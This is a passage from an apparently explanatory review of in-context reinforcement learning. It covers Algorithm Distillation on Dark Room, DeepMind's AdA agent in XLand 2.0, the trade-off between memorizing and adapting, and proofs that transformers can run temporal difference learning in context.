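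Such replay fails in Key-to-Door, where the start is random. The agent also has two places to remember, and it may know the key's position but not yet the door's. It therefore has to go where the first reward appeared, then where the second did, and search for whichever is missing. This rule is still simple, and another result suggests that the network learned a less general version of it. After training on 1, 9 or 18 combinations of key and door positions, the transformer did not improve on new ones. With 37 to 151 it improved a little, and the best results came from 1,212 and 2,424. At 151 combinations, each of the 81 cells holds the key fewer than twice on average, and at 1,212 about 15 times. A network that learned a general rule for reaching any recorded position might need fewer combinations, whereas one that learns the way to each cell separately needs most cells to have been goals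 during training.

The rule doesn't quite fit the results. If one success in the record is enough, the agent should go straight to the goal however clumsy the rest of the record is, but it improved more slowly when it started from a weak policy than from a good one. This may be partly because weak records contain fewer successes. The published curves also average over 100 runs, so sudden jumps at different times would look like a gradual rise. Marks's extra clause about clumsiness would explain the rest.

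The other is speed. Another reader asked why a network trained to reproduce learning histories learns so much faster than the histories show, and suggested that copying the last good run may be so easy to learn that the network learns it instead of other habits. Laskin and colleagues' explanation is that the logs themselves show faster learning. If so, changing the spacing of the logged episodes should change the result. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) found that keeping too few episodes makes in-context learning unstable or prevents it. This favors the view that the network imitates the pace of improvement, but it isn't decisive, because thinned-out histories also contain fewer of the first successes from which a network could learn Marks's rule.

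The bandit is the hardest case for the rule. "Return to where the reward was" means pulling an arm again after it gives a reward and switching to another arm at random after it doesn't. Suppose one arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other nine do so 10% of the time. The agent stays on the good arm for 10 pulls at a time on average and on each bad arm for 1.1. But it lands on a bad arm nine times as often, so only half of its pulls go to the good arm and it averages a reward of 0.5 per pull. An algorithm like UCB, which tracks each arm's average reward, gets close to 0.9. Laskin and colleagues modeled their bandits on those in RL², where rewards are random in this way. If theirs were too, a network that nearly matches UCB must keep something like a tally for each arm.

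### What would settle it

Marks named a result that would change the verdict. If a transformer trained on Dark Room could learn a task of a different kind in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes, this would be strong evidence of a fairly general learning algorithm inside the network. (Marks called such a network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself carries out optimization.)

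One reply argued that both sides could be right, since a network can learn some of the algorithm even on narrow tasks, and later work would use broader ones. Marks answered that the real bottleneck is context length, because an agent in a large environment with random outcomes can't estimate the probabilities if its past observations keep dropping out of the context. Two years later, when contexts had grown much longer, Marks still expected in-context reinforcement learning to add very little compared with ordinary training. Another reader found the result unsurprising either way, because a model that can imitate agents should be able to imitate a crude learner.

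Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They write that when a network with fixed weights does well on tasks that differ from its training tasks, the "only plausible explanation" seems to be a reinforcement learning process inside the network. This is too strong for Dark Room, because Marks's rule also handles a new goal. The strength of the evidence from an unseen task depends on how it differs from the training tasks. Run and Ding accordingly distinguish networks that memorize, networks that identify which of several familiar systems they are in, and networks that learn in context. They consider the range of training histories the critical choice.

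### Better training on the same tasks

Many later variants keep the original tasks and change the training. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on 6,233 Key-to-Door combinations and tests on the other 328. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) trains on 80 goal positions in Dark Room and tests on 20. High scores on such splits can't resolve Marks's objection, because the simple rule applies to all of these tasks.

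A harder variant scrambles the controls. The goal is always in the same corner, but the five actions (four moves and standing still) are shuffled in one of 120 ways, so "left" may move the agent up. The filtering experiments include this task, with 108 shuffles for training and 12 for testing. Lee and colleagues had earlier tried decision pretraining on it, and their transformer found the best policy for all 20 held-out shuffles from 100 steps of recorded experience. Remembering where the reward is doesn't help here, because only the effects of the actions vary. But the agent could still succeed with another short rule, which is to try each action and note which way it moves.

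Other researchers replaced imitation with training on value. In Algorithm Distillation, the transformer learns to copy weak actions as faithfully as strong ones. A value-based method instead trains it to estimate $Q$, the total future reward to expect after each action. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, use the target

$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(x_{t+1}, a')$$

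where $x_{t+1}$ is the next observation together with the record so far. If a step costs 0.04 and the best action after it is worth 0.50, the target is 0.46. After training, the network takes whichever action has the highest estimate given its context. Lin and colleagues report strong gains over imitation when the recordings come from random behavior. They also point out that the training program computes this target, so its use in training doesn't show that the network carries out the same update when it acts.

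Tarasov and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using more than 150 datasets from grid rooms and simulated robots. Their best value-based method beat Algorithm Distillation by an average of 28.8% on unseen goals in the grid rooms. The gap was clearest when the recordings covered only the early, unskilled part of learning. Algorithm Distillation also depended more on having several histories for each task.

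For one test, called Janus, they recorded learning histories in two versions of a 19 × 19 Dark Room in which the actions had different effects, for example with all directions reversed. They then placed the trained networks in a room where each version applied in one half. Every method, including the value-based ones, did worse there than in an ordinary room. A learner that tracked what its actions do in each place could cope with this room after enough practice. The drop suggests that the networks work out which of the two familiar versions they are in and have trouble when both apply.

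### Distillation on more varied tasks

XLand-MiniGrid's grid worlds vary in rules as well as layout, so remembering a position is not enough to solve them. On a small dataset from this family, Tarasov and colleagues measured a mean last-episode return of 0.21 for Algorithm Distillation and 0.45 for the best value-based method. In earlier work, Algorithm Distillation had reached about 0.4 with 100 times as much data and more than three times as many test episodes. Distillation can therefore produce useful behavior beyond goal-finding, though testing on the same family of rules used in training is still some way from what Marks asked for.

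Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, scaled Algorithm Distillation up to 87 tasks from four domains, including simulated robot hands, walking robots and industrial control. Instead of recording real learning histories, they made artificial ones by mixing random noise into a skilled controller's actions and gradually removing it, so that the recording looks like a learner getting better. These recordings show improvement without exploration, which may limit what a network can learn from them about searching.

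The trained model, with 300 million weights, started poorly on its training tasks and approached the skilled controllers over repeated episodes. It also adapted when the researchers changed gravity by 10% or thickened the air, although it needed more episodes. On new tasks it mostly failed. It reached 47% of the expert score at unlocking a door with a robot arm and 31% at opening a door with robot hands. It did no better than random actions at picking an object from a bin, and worse than random on a task with a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the model cannot yet handle significantly new tasks, and note that 87 training tasks is few compared with the task sets in the grid-world experiments.

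In *Vintix II*, Polubarov and colleagues switched to decision pretraining, which trains the model to predict a skilled controller's action, and widened the training to 209 tasks in ten domains. When given expert recordings on 46 held-out tasks, the model reached at least 75% of expert performance in four domains. Starting from an empty context, it did about as well as with recordings in eight of the ten domains, but not in the two robot manipulation benchmarks where the first model had failed. The researchers describe its ability to explore as limited. It also has separate input and output layers for each type of robot or system, so it can't be used in an entirely new domain.

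Two projects come closer to Marks's test by making the training tasks as different from one another as possible. Kirsch et al. (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, trained transformers on recorded reinforcement learning experience altered by random projections, which mix up the agent's observations and actions so that one task becomes many that look unrelated. The transformers then learned in context on control problems outside the training distribution, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot run.

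In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) generated tasks by randomizing both the effects of actions and the rewards, so that no goal, map or set of controls carries over from one task to the next. They also made the most valuable states exponentially unlikely to be reached by random moves, so random exploration is not a workable way to find them. Their recordings come from seven kinds of policy, including a Q-learning program, but the labels are optimal actions, so the method combines Algorithm Distillation with decision pretraining. According to an earlier version of the work, *OmniRL* (2025), the trained network could also handle standard test environments it had never encountered, including a cliff walk, a frozen lake, a pendulum and games with several agents.

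This is close to what Marks wanted to see, since a rule for finding a fixed goal in an empty room would not balance a pendulum. But neither network gained this ability from training on Dark Room alone. In the randomized worlds, a network had to train on at least 10,000 different tasks before it could learn new ones. With fewer, it could only recognize tasks like those in its training. The networks that could adapt to a wider range of tasks also took longer to do so. An agent with Marks's rule reaches the goal in Dark Room every time after a single success, because the rule relies on the goal staying in place. A more general learner would first have to learn that the goal doesn't move.

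## How far does the adaptation reach beyond the training tasks?

DeepMind's agent AdA, introduced in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, had a pool of 25 billion training tasks. The networks in randomized worlds needed at least 10,000 before they could learn new ones. Hoppmann and Scholz organize their survey of meta-reinforcement learning as a progression toward AdA. AdA's results are the most detailed record of where adaptation carries over to new tasks and where it stops.

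### A world with hidden rules

AdA trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D environment that it sees in first person. Each task combines a world (a terrain with objects) and a game (a goal and some rules). A goal is a simple condition such as "hold a black cube", and AdA gets a reward on every frame in which the condition is true.

Each *production rule* has a condition and a result. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. A game can hide a whole rule from the player, or only one of its objects or the relation that triggers it (near, touching, holding and so on). The player has to discover the hidden parts by experiment.

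The task generator creates a chain of rules leading to the goal, then adds up to ten useless objects and some dead-end rules. A dead-end rule can use up something the player needs, making the goal unreachable for the rest of that attempt. An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps for the agent, and then the world resets. Training lifetimes ranged from one to six attempts.

### Curriculum, memory and teacher

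AdA learned to maximize reward over a lifetime, as RL² did, but at this scale that needed three additions.

AdA was trained with a curriculum because most randomly drawn tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything. The training program kept a list of the 1,000 tasks on which AdA's predictions of its own future reward were furthest off, and trained only on those. It measured the error on AdA's last attempt at each task, because errors on early attempts may only reflect exploration. The tasks on the list grew more complex as AdA improved, although the procedure did not select for complexity directly.

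AdA's memory was a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its internal values from earlier steps and attends to them. Each layer stored values from the previous 300 steps. Those values summarize still earlier steps, so with six layers the memory can in principle reach back 1,800 steps, or six attempts of the maximum length.

The third addition was a teacher, a smaller agent with 23 million weights in its transformer that the team trained first. They then trained AdA, whose transformer had 169 million weights, for 100 billion steps. For the first 4 billion steps, training also pulled AdA's action probabilities towards the teacher's, though AdA still chose its own actions. In a separate comparison, a transformer with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million when both started from scratch, but clearly better when it had the smaller one as a teacher.

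### What the learned model is for

AdA does not plan its moves through explicit search, although the team describes it as model-based. It learns by an algorithm that Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Muesli* to get the benefit of a learned model without searching it during play. MuZero, the earlier program they compared it with, runs a tree search over its model before each move. Muesli matched MuZero's results on Atari games while choosing actions directly from the policy network.

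During training, the model looks one step ahead and estimates how much better or worse each action is than the policy's average, a quantity called the advantage. The algorithm then forms a slightly better policy to use as a target:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{prior}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\text{clip}(\text{adv}(s,a), -1, 1)\big)$$

If the old policy gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each and their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, the target probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and training moves the network towards them. AdA's model also learns to predict rewards, values and action probabilities up to four steps ahead.

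When AdA plays, the transformer reads the history and the network outputs action probabilities before the model predicts any future steps. The comparison of actions took place during training, and its result is stored in the weights. We can't tell from the agent's design whether the transformer also makes some kind of comparison as it reads the history.

### Results on new tasks

The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator. None of the games (combinations of goal and rules) or terrains had occurred in training. AdA got 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 attempts at a task, and the team compared its score on the last attempt with the best score of a copy of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks.

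AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks when given more attempts. The largest gain came from allowing two attempts instead of one, but it kept improving up to 13 attempts, more than twice as many as in the longest training lifetime. On the first attempt, it did as well as an agent trained only on single attempts.

AdA's first attempt scored the same whether it had one attempt or eight, even though its input includes the number of attempts remaining. An ideal explorer sometimes gives up early reward to gain information, as the bandit network did when it pulled the informative arm. The team acknowledges that XLand may seldom reward such a sacrifice. It also notes that training discouraged the sacrifice by counting reward from every attempt and discounting later rewards.

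### Hitting a dead end and recovering

The team also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand, to cover situations that people find intuitive. In one of them, Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. Under two hidden rules, bringing the right objects together creates the cube, and bringing the wrong ones together destroys objects the player needs. The terrain has drops the player can't climb back up, and it blocks much of the view.

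On its first one or two attempts, AdA tries combinations and finds either the solution or the dead end. If it hits the dead end, the attempt fails. Once it has found the combination that works, it collects the right objects more directly on later attempts. When AdA was given eight attempts, its score on the last was close to that of the copy that had trained on the task.

AdA has to remember which objects react and how, which is much more than returning to a remembered place. It still needs the reset to recover, because it cannot undo the mistake within the same attempt. The particular rules were new, but the generator had put dead ends into AdA's training games, so its weights could already encode a general tendency to avoid repeating a combination that destroys something useful. AdA then had to learn from context only which combination to avoid.

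The team calls this behavior "hypothesis-driven exploration". The scores and trajectories show that AdA tries structured combinations and uses the outcome, but they would look much the same if it simply tried untested pairs until one worked.

### The comparison with people

To measure how quickly people solve the same 30 tasks, the team recruited 100 players and gave each of them 23 practice tasks to learn the controls. Each player saw any given task with only one preset number of attempts, because a person's memory can't be reset between lifetimes. This left about 19 players for each combination of task and number of attempts.

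Median scores rose with more attempts for both people and AdA, and AdA's rose at least as steeply. Absolute scores are harder to compare than rates of improvement because players reported lag and the reference for a good score came from a version of AdA, so the team also plotted each group against its own best result. Each group could do some tasks that the other could not. AdA solved a version of Small Workstation, in which the player combines eight objects on a high plateau without knocking them off, but people did not, probably because the controls were too demanding.

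"Human timescale" in the title refers to the number of attempts on a new task. Before those attempts, AdA had already trained for more than a century of simulated play, and the human players had a lifetime of experience with real objects plus 23 practice tasks.

### Where AdA failed

In the Spacer Tool task, two objects have to end up close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. People solved the task, but AdA did not. The team notes that tasks that require moving one object with another are extremely rare in XLand.

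One possible explanation is that AdA never tried pushing with a tool. This takes several deliberate steps, and the reward comes only at the end, so an agent that never tries it gets no evidence that it works. In Wrong Pair Disappears, by contrast, an agent that tries pairs more or less at random will eventually find the right one.

But the team also tried showing AdA how to solve the tasks. An expert human player controlled its body during the first attempt while AdA's memory recorded what happened, and AdA then took over. AdA did better than the human demonstrator on two of the six tasks tested this way. It still failed on Spacer Tool and on Transform to Transport, where the player has to turn a fragile object into something that can be carried and then turn it back. Even the copy of AdA that had trained further on the hand-made tasks failed at Spacer Tool. Lack of exploration therefore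 can't be the whole explanation, because the demonstration put the solution in the context and AdA's weights gave it no way to use it.

The team tested demonstrations by a trained agent on all 30 tasks and found the same limit, though it was less pronounced. AdA could usually repeat a solution that needed one or two rules. With three or more, it tended to remember some of them and go back to exploring for the rest.

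AdA had a milder failure in a pair of tasks that differ only in whether the player has to fetch a black cube on the left or a yellow cube on the right. Both cubes go out of sight along the way. AdA did worse when the target was the yellow cube, and tended to walk to the black one instead. The team suspects that training left it with a preference for black cubes or for the left. A single demonstration corrected the problem.

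These results suggest that success on a new obstacle depends on whether its solution resembles something that was rewarded in training. Trying another route when a corridor is blocked is probably part of any agent's training in mazes. If the only way through is to lever the block aside with a plank, an agent that has never used one object to move another is likely to fail however many attempts it gets. The theory's guarantee on its performance weakens because the training distribution gave such tasks almost no weight. A wider task generator could presumably teach tool use as well, so the Spacer Tool result shows a limit of this training set and is only weak evidence about the limits of the method.

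### What made AdA adapt

The team varied the ingredients one at a time, usually with smaller versions of the agent:

| What varied | Comparison | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher scores with more tasks, and a larger gain for the larger of two transformers |
| Terrain | One empty room or many worlds | In the empty room, scores fell once the transformer passed 42 million weights; with many worlds they kept rising to at least 75 million |
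| Size of the transformer | 6 to 265 million weights | Larger was better, above all with many attempts |
| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer was better, even when every attempt already fitted |
| Attempts per training lifetime | Up to 6 or up to 24 | With 6, no gains after the 13th attempt; with 24, gains in lifetimes of over 30 minutes |
| Choice of tasks | Random or by curriculum | Much better with a curriculum |

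Longer memory did not help in long lifetimes unless training also included long lifetimes. The terrain comparison is harder to interpret than the others because the two sets of agents had different teachers.

The pool of 200 million tasks combined only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, so the same games and terrains kept coming back, which could explain why a larger pool still helped. The larger pool had 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Larger transformers gained more from it, which suggests that they were more prone to overfit the smaller pool.

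### Adapting or memorizing

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines why a network would learn to adapt if it can do better in training by memorizing. The study trained transformers to predict sequences and labels, then compared each network with two ideal predictors. The *memorizing* predictor assumes that the present task is one of those seen in training and works out which. The *generalizing* predictor assumes only that the task comes from the same broad family as the training tasks.

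Suppose the task is to predict the color of balls drawn from an urn, and training used just two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%. After four red balls and one of another color, the memorizing predictor puts almost all its probability on the first urn and gives red a probability of 0.79. The generalizing predictor uses the same counting rule as the coin-tossing network and gives 5/7, or 0.71. If the urn is the first one, the memorizing predictor is more accurate. Now suppose the urn is new and 60% of its balls are red. After 60 reds in 100 draws, the generalizing predictor gives 61/102, or 0.60. The memorizing predictor now puts virtually all its probability on the 80% urn and gives 0.80, and further draws will not improve its prediction.

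Both predictors use the context, so even the memorizer adapts, but only among the tasks it learned in training.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks ended up close to the memorizing predictor when trained on few tasks and close to the generalizing one when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network generalized first and then switched to memorizing with longer training. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing fits the training tasks better, but storing more of them requires a more complex solution, and training favors simple solutions until enough evidence has built up against them.

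*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) had reported this kind of decline in a setting meant to encourage in-context learning. The ability appeared, peaked and faded during training, while the network's accuracy without help from the context rose. The training loss kept falling, so it did not reveal the change. Earlier experiments in the same setting had ended too soon to show it. The fading was surprising because the context always contained enough information to solve the task.

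*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen et al., 2024) offers a partial explanation. In its model, a network has two predictors, one that relies on stored knowledge and one that copies from the context, and it uses whichever does better on a given input. Stored knowledge works poorly for inputs the network has rarely seen, so the network relies on the context when data are rare and varied. But the error from stored knowledge shrinks each time an input comes up again, while the error from copying can't fall below a floor set by irrelevant examples in the context. With enough repetition, the network switches to stored knowledge. The model doesn't explain why the network would stop using the context when both predictors could do equally well, a question the paper leaves open. Chan and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini Nano, to memorize certain data,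 and its in-context learning got worse.

Training on more tasks may prevent the loss altogether. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a critical number of training tasks, about 7,000 in its setting, above which a network never switches to memorizing. Below that, the time until the switch grows roughly as one over the square of the gap to the critical number. Going from 5,000 tasks to 6,000 halves the gap, so the switch would take about four times as long to happen.

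In all of these experiments, the network makes predictions and does not choose its own evidence, so they are only a guide to agents like AdA. A rough calculation suggests that AdA's task pool was too large for storing solutions to individual tasks to have helped much. Even if each lifetime had been a single ten-second attempt, 100 billion steps would have covered about 1.3 billion lifetimes, or 5% of the pool. Learning what *kinds* of solution tend to work did help, which is consistent with AdA's failure at Spacer Tool.

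### Unfamiliar houses

Later agents have longer memories and face more realistic tests. In *ReLIC*, Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to find small objects in furnished houses from camera images. In each episode, the robot starts at a random place and has up to 500 steps to reach a named type of object. The house and its contents stay the same throughout the robot's lifetime, but the target changes between episodes. The robot therefore benefits from remembering objects it passed while looking for something else, which goes beyond returning to where the reward was.

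The agent's success rate in houses it had never seen rose from 23% in the first episode to 43% after 15. With more training, it passed 55% after 80 episodes with 32,000 steps of experience in its context, although it had trained with contexts of only 4,000 steps. Another version, trained with contexts of 64,000 steps, was still improving after 175 episodes. An agent with AdA's type of memory succeeded about 10% of the time and did not improve, but it trained for only 500 million steps, a small fraction of AdA's training.

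The adaptation appeared late in training: after 52 million and 157 million steps, the agent did no better with experience of a house than without it. Between 262 million and 367 million steps, its success rate rose by 2 percentage points in the first episode and by 10 points after 15 episodes. Elawady and colleagues found that adaptation emerged only if the agent could not overfit its training data, which they prevented by scattering the objects differently each time. This is the clearest sign that memorizing and adapting also compete in reinforcement learning.

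The houses are new, but the agent does the same job it trained for. *METTA* (2026) tests a larger change on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, by holding out whole families of tasks. Its agent, which also relies on a long memory, had a success rate up to about 40% higher than other methods on the unseen families, while Vintix mostly failed on new manipulation tasks. The METTA agent's internal summaries of its context grouped tasks by family and placed new tasks near related families from training. *METTA* presents this as a sign of generalization, but it could also mean that the agent treats a new task as a variant of one it knows.

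### Unfamiliar and damaged bodies

Walking with a changed body comes closest to handling an obstacle in the ordinary sense, because the robot's usual way of moving no longer works. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one network to control 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The network isn't given a description of the body it controls, so it has to infer this from the results of its movements. Its memory reaches back up to 18 seconds and across falls.

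In simulation, the network controlled ten real robot designs that had not been in its training. Each robot was scored on how far it got towards a goal on rough ground, with a maximum of 1. The network averaged 0.96 without warm-up and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while networks trained for each robot averaged 0.99. A network that received a description of the body but had only a short memory averaged 0.78, so a longer record of the robot's movements appears to have helped more than the description. The largest gain from practice, from 0.87 to 0.96, came on a two-legged robot without ankles, which fell on its early attempts.

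Liu and colleagues then altered physical robots:

- They locked one knee of a four-legged robot. It tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking after two or three seconds. Training had included no three-legged robots.
- They cut off a robot's lower legs. It stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds, then began to swing its thighs widely and moved forward.
- They ran a robot on two legs with no ankle motors. It fell on the first attempt, and by the third it walked steadily and withstood pushes.
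- They locked the wheels of a rolling robot. It switched to walking, and went back to rolling when they released the wheels.

These are single demonstrations without success rates. Training included both walking and rolling robots, so the robot with locked wheels may only have switched between two skills it already had, like the agent in the corridor with a trained detour. The robot that fell and then walked on its third attempt is a better example of learning from failure, because its body and task stayed the same and only its record changed.

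Neither the house-finding agent nor the walking robots had rewards in their context. Their inputs were observations, plus past actions for the robots, and rewards were used only to train the weights. A bandit player needs to see rewards because nothing else distinguishes a good arm from a bad one. A robot can detect a fall from its own sensors, so it mainly learns in context how its body responds. By a strict definition this is adaptation through trial and error, but without reward to guide it.

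## Can a transformer run a reinforcement learning algorithm as it reads its context?

AdA's scores show which tasks it can adapt to, but not how a network with fixed weights gets from its record to a better action. One proposal is that the network runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the record each time it reads it, with each layer doing one step. Since 2024, researchers have written down weights that make a transformer do this, mostly for temporal difference learning.

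### Temporal difference learning

The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it keeps to its present policy. One way to estimate it, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the end of an episode and see what the return was. Temporal difference learning (TD), which Richard Sutton published in 1988, doesn't wait. After each step, it moves the value of the state the agent has just left towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state:

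$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $s'$ the next state, $r$ the reward and α the step size. The quantity in brackets is the *TD error*, which measures how much better or worse the step turned out than previously estimated.

Take the last two cells of a corridor, A and then B, and suppose that the step from B reaches the goal and pays 1. (Steps cost nothing here.) The step size is 0.5, the discount is 0.9, and both values start at 0. The goal ends the episode, so its own value is 0:

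- Updating B gives 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5.
- Updating A then gives 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225.

A has gained value although the step from A paid nothing. With more updates, the values approach 1 and 0.9.

The result depends on the order of the updates. If the agent updates both cells at once from their old values, A stays at 0 in the first round, because B's old value is 0, and reaches 0.225 in the second. Batch TD works this way, going over the same stored transitions repeatedly. It is the version a transformer can run, with one round per layer.

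### One attention layer as one round of updates

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the weights for a transformer with *linear attention*. Linear attention omits the softmax, so the match scores multiply the values directly and can be negative.

Each entry in the context except the last describes one transition. It contains the state's *features* (a list of numbers describing the state), the next state's features multiplied by γ, and the reward. The last entry, the query, contains the features of the state whose value the network should estimate, followed by zeros. A layer can change only the last number in each entry, which starts out as the reward in each transition. To update an entry, the layer multiplies the last number of each transition by a score and adds up the results. The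 score compares the state features in that transition with the discounted next-state features minus the state features in the entry being updated.

With these scores, the last number in each transition is always that transition's current TD error, and the last number in the query is the estimated value with a minus sign. The layers together carry out

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\big(R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top \phi_j\big)\,\phi_j$$

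where $\phi_j$ are the features of the $j$-th state, $R_{j+1}$ is the reward that followed, $n$ is the number of transitions, and the value of a state is $w^\top\phi$. The list $w$ appears nowhere in the network, which keeps only the errors and the answer to the query.

In the two-cell example, the context holds two transitions, so the factor 1/n supplies the step size of 0.5:

| After layer | Value of B | Value of A | TD error of the step from B | TD error of the step from A |
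|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.34 |

The first layer adds half of B's error to B's value. B is now worth 0.5, so the error for the step from A rises to 0.45. The second layer adds half of that error to A's value, giving 0.225, as in the hand calculation.

The construction requires nearly all the weights to be zero and the rest to form a few blocks in exact positions. It also requires the context to follow the set layout, with the discount already multiplied in, and a mask that stops the query from influencing the transitions. Under these assumptions, a 15-layer transformer with a single set of weights made smaller errors on average as its context grew, across 300 random tasks with different states, rewards and policies.

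### Does training find these weights?

Some weights should be able to do this, since a large enough network can approximate almost any function. It is more surprising that training can find them. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer, with the same weights in every layer, on 4,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a small row of states used to test value estimates. They trained it only to estimate values accurately and left every weight free to change. Averaged over 30 runs, the final weights closely matched the construction, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the output.

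The paper also gives weights that make the same network run another method, residual gradient, but training led to TD. TD did not appear when the chain's transition probabilities or the features of its states stayed the same in every task. This fits the earlier evidence that networks learn to adapt only if their training tasks vary enough.

The training algorithm was itself a form of TD, so the network might just have copied the rule that trained it. Wang, Chandra and Zhang tested this by training a 30-layer version on Monte Carlo returns instead, and it learned the same TD weights. They also proved that, in the limit of many layers, these weights are among the best possible for both kinds of training. The likely reason is that both kinds reward accurate estimates, which the TD weights produce. If the context lists every state with its true average successor, the average error after $L$ layers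 is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest value, which is about 4% of that value for 30 layers and a discount of 0.9.

Like theirs, the 2024 proof leaves open whether training must reach the TD weights. It covers one layer and shows only that once the weights enter a certain set, the average update keeps them there.

### Softmax attention

Transformers in practical use keep the softmax, and Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a construction for this case in *Beyond Linear Attention*. It uses two attention heads, which are separate attention operations within one layer. One head keeps each state's current value in a spare slot of its entry, and the other keeps the discounted value of the next state. Each value then changes by a weighted average of the TD errors in the context, with more weight on transitions that began in similar states. They call the algorithm weighted softmax TD.

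The averaging can credit a state with rewards that belong to another. Suppose a query from cell A puts 90% of its attention on the step from A and 10% on the step from B, and those steps have errors of 0 and 1 in the first layer. A's value then rises by 0.1 only because A looks a little like B. The proof that the estimates converge therefore requires more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention to go to its own transitions, which is 95% for a discount of 0.9. Even then, the guaranteed reduction in error is less than 5% per layer at that discount, and the error stops falling at a level that is lower for longer contexts.

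When Xie, Chen and colleagues trained such a network on 3,000 random chains, the pattern of a TD update appeared only after attention became fairly concentrated in this way. Their paper shows the weights from the point in training that best matched the theory, so these weights are weaker evidence about where training ends up.

In both constructions, the number of layers limits the number of updates. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, removed this limit by letting a single linear layer write out intermediate results and read them back. Each result is the output of one round of batch TD. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the length of the record. After that, reducing the error further requires more experience.

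### From judging a policy to improving it

An agent also has to choose actions, and all of these constructions only estimate how good a fixed policy is. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, extended the approach to two standard algorithms that improve a policy. *SARSA*, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, applies the TD update to pairs of a state and an action:

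$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest $Q$. *Actor-critic* keeps a value estimate, the critic, and a separate policy, the actor. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it.

In Liang and Lai's design, one layer of linear attention reads the last 20 transitions and the current list of value weights, then returns an updated list. An outside program uses the updated list to choose the next 20 actions, then passes it back to the layer with the new transitions. The network's own weights stay fixed, but the network does less than RL² or AdA, which choose the actions themselves and get no running summary from outside.

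They trained the network to copy the textbook update and proved that an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges exponentially fast to the right weights, if training starts close enough to them and the tasks are varied enough. For value estimates under a fixed policy, Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) later proved convergence from any starting point in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, though for a simplified training objective.

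The experiments used random tasks with nine states and four actions. The weights that matter started from small random values and not from a point near the solution, so the experiments went beyond the guarantee. Liang and Lai measured the average return on 100 new tasks:

| Training tasks | Network copying SARSA | Network copying actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
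| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| *Textbook algorithm itself* | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The success depended on the type of attention and the form of the input. With softmax attention instead of linear attention, the SARSA network reached only 0.11 to 0.14, against 0.40 for the textbook algorithm in that comparison. This doesn't contradict the softmax result from Xie, Chen and colleagues, whose network runs a modified algorithm and only evaluates a policy, but policy improvement still has no working version for the usual kind of transformer, which uses softmax attention. The actor-critic network also needed some of its arithmetic done in advance. When Liang and Lai gave it the plain description of each action instead, it leveled off at about 0.31.

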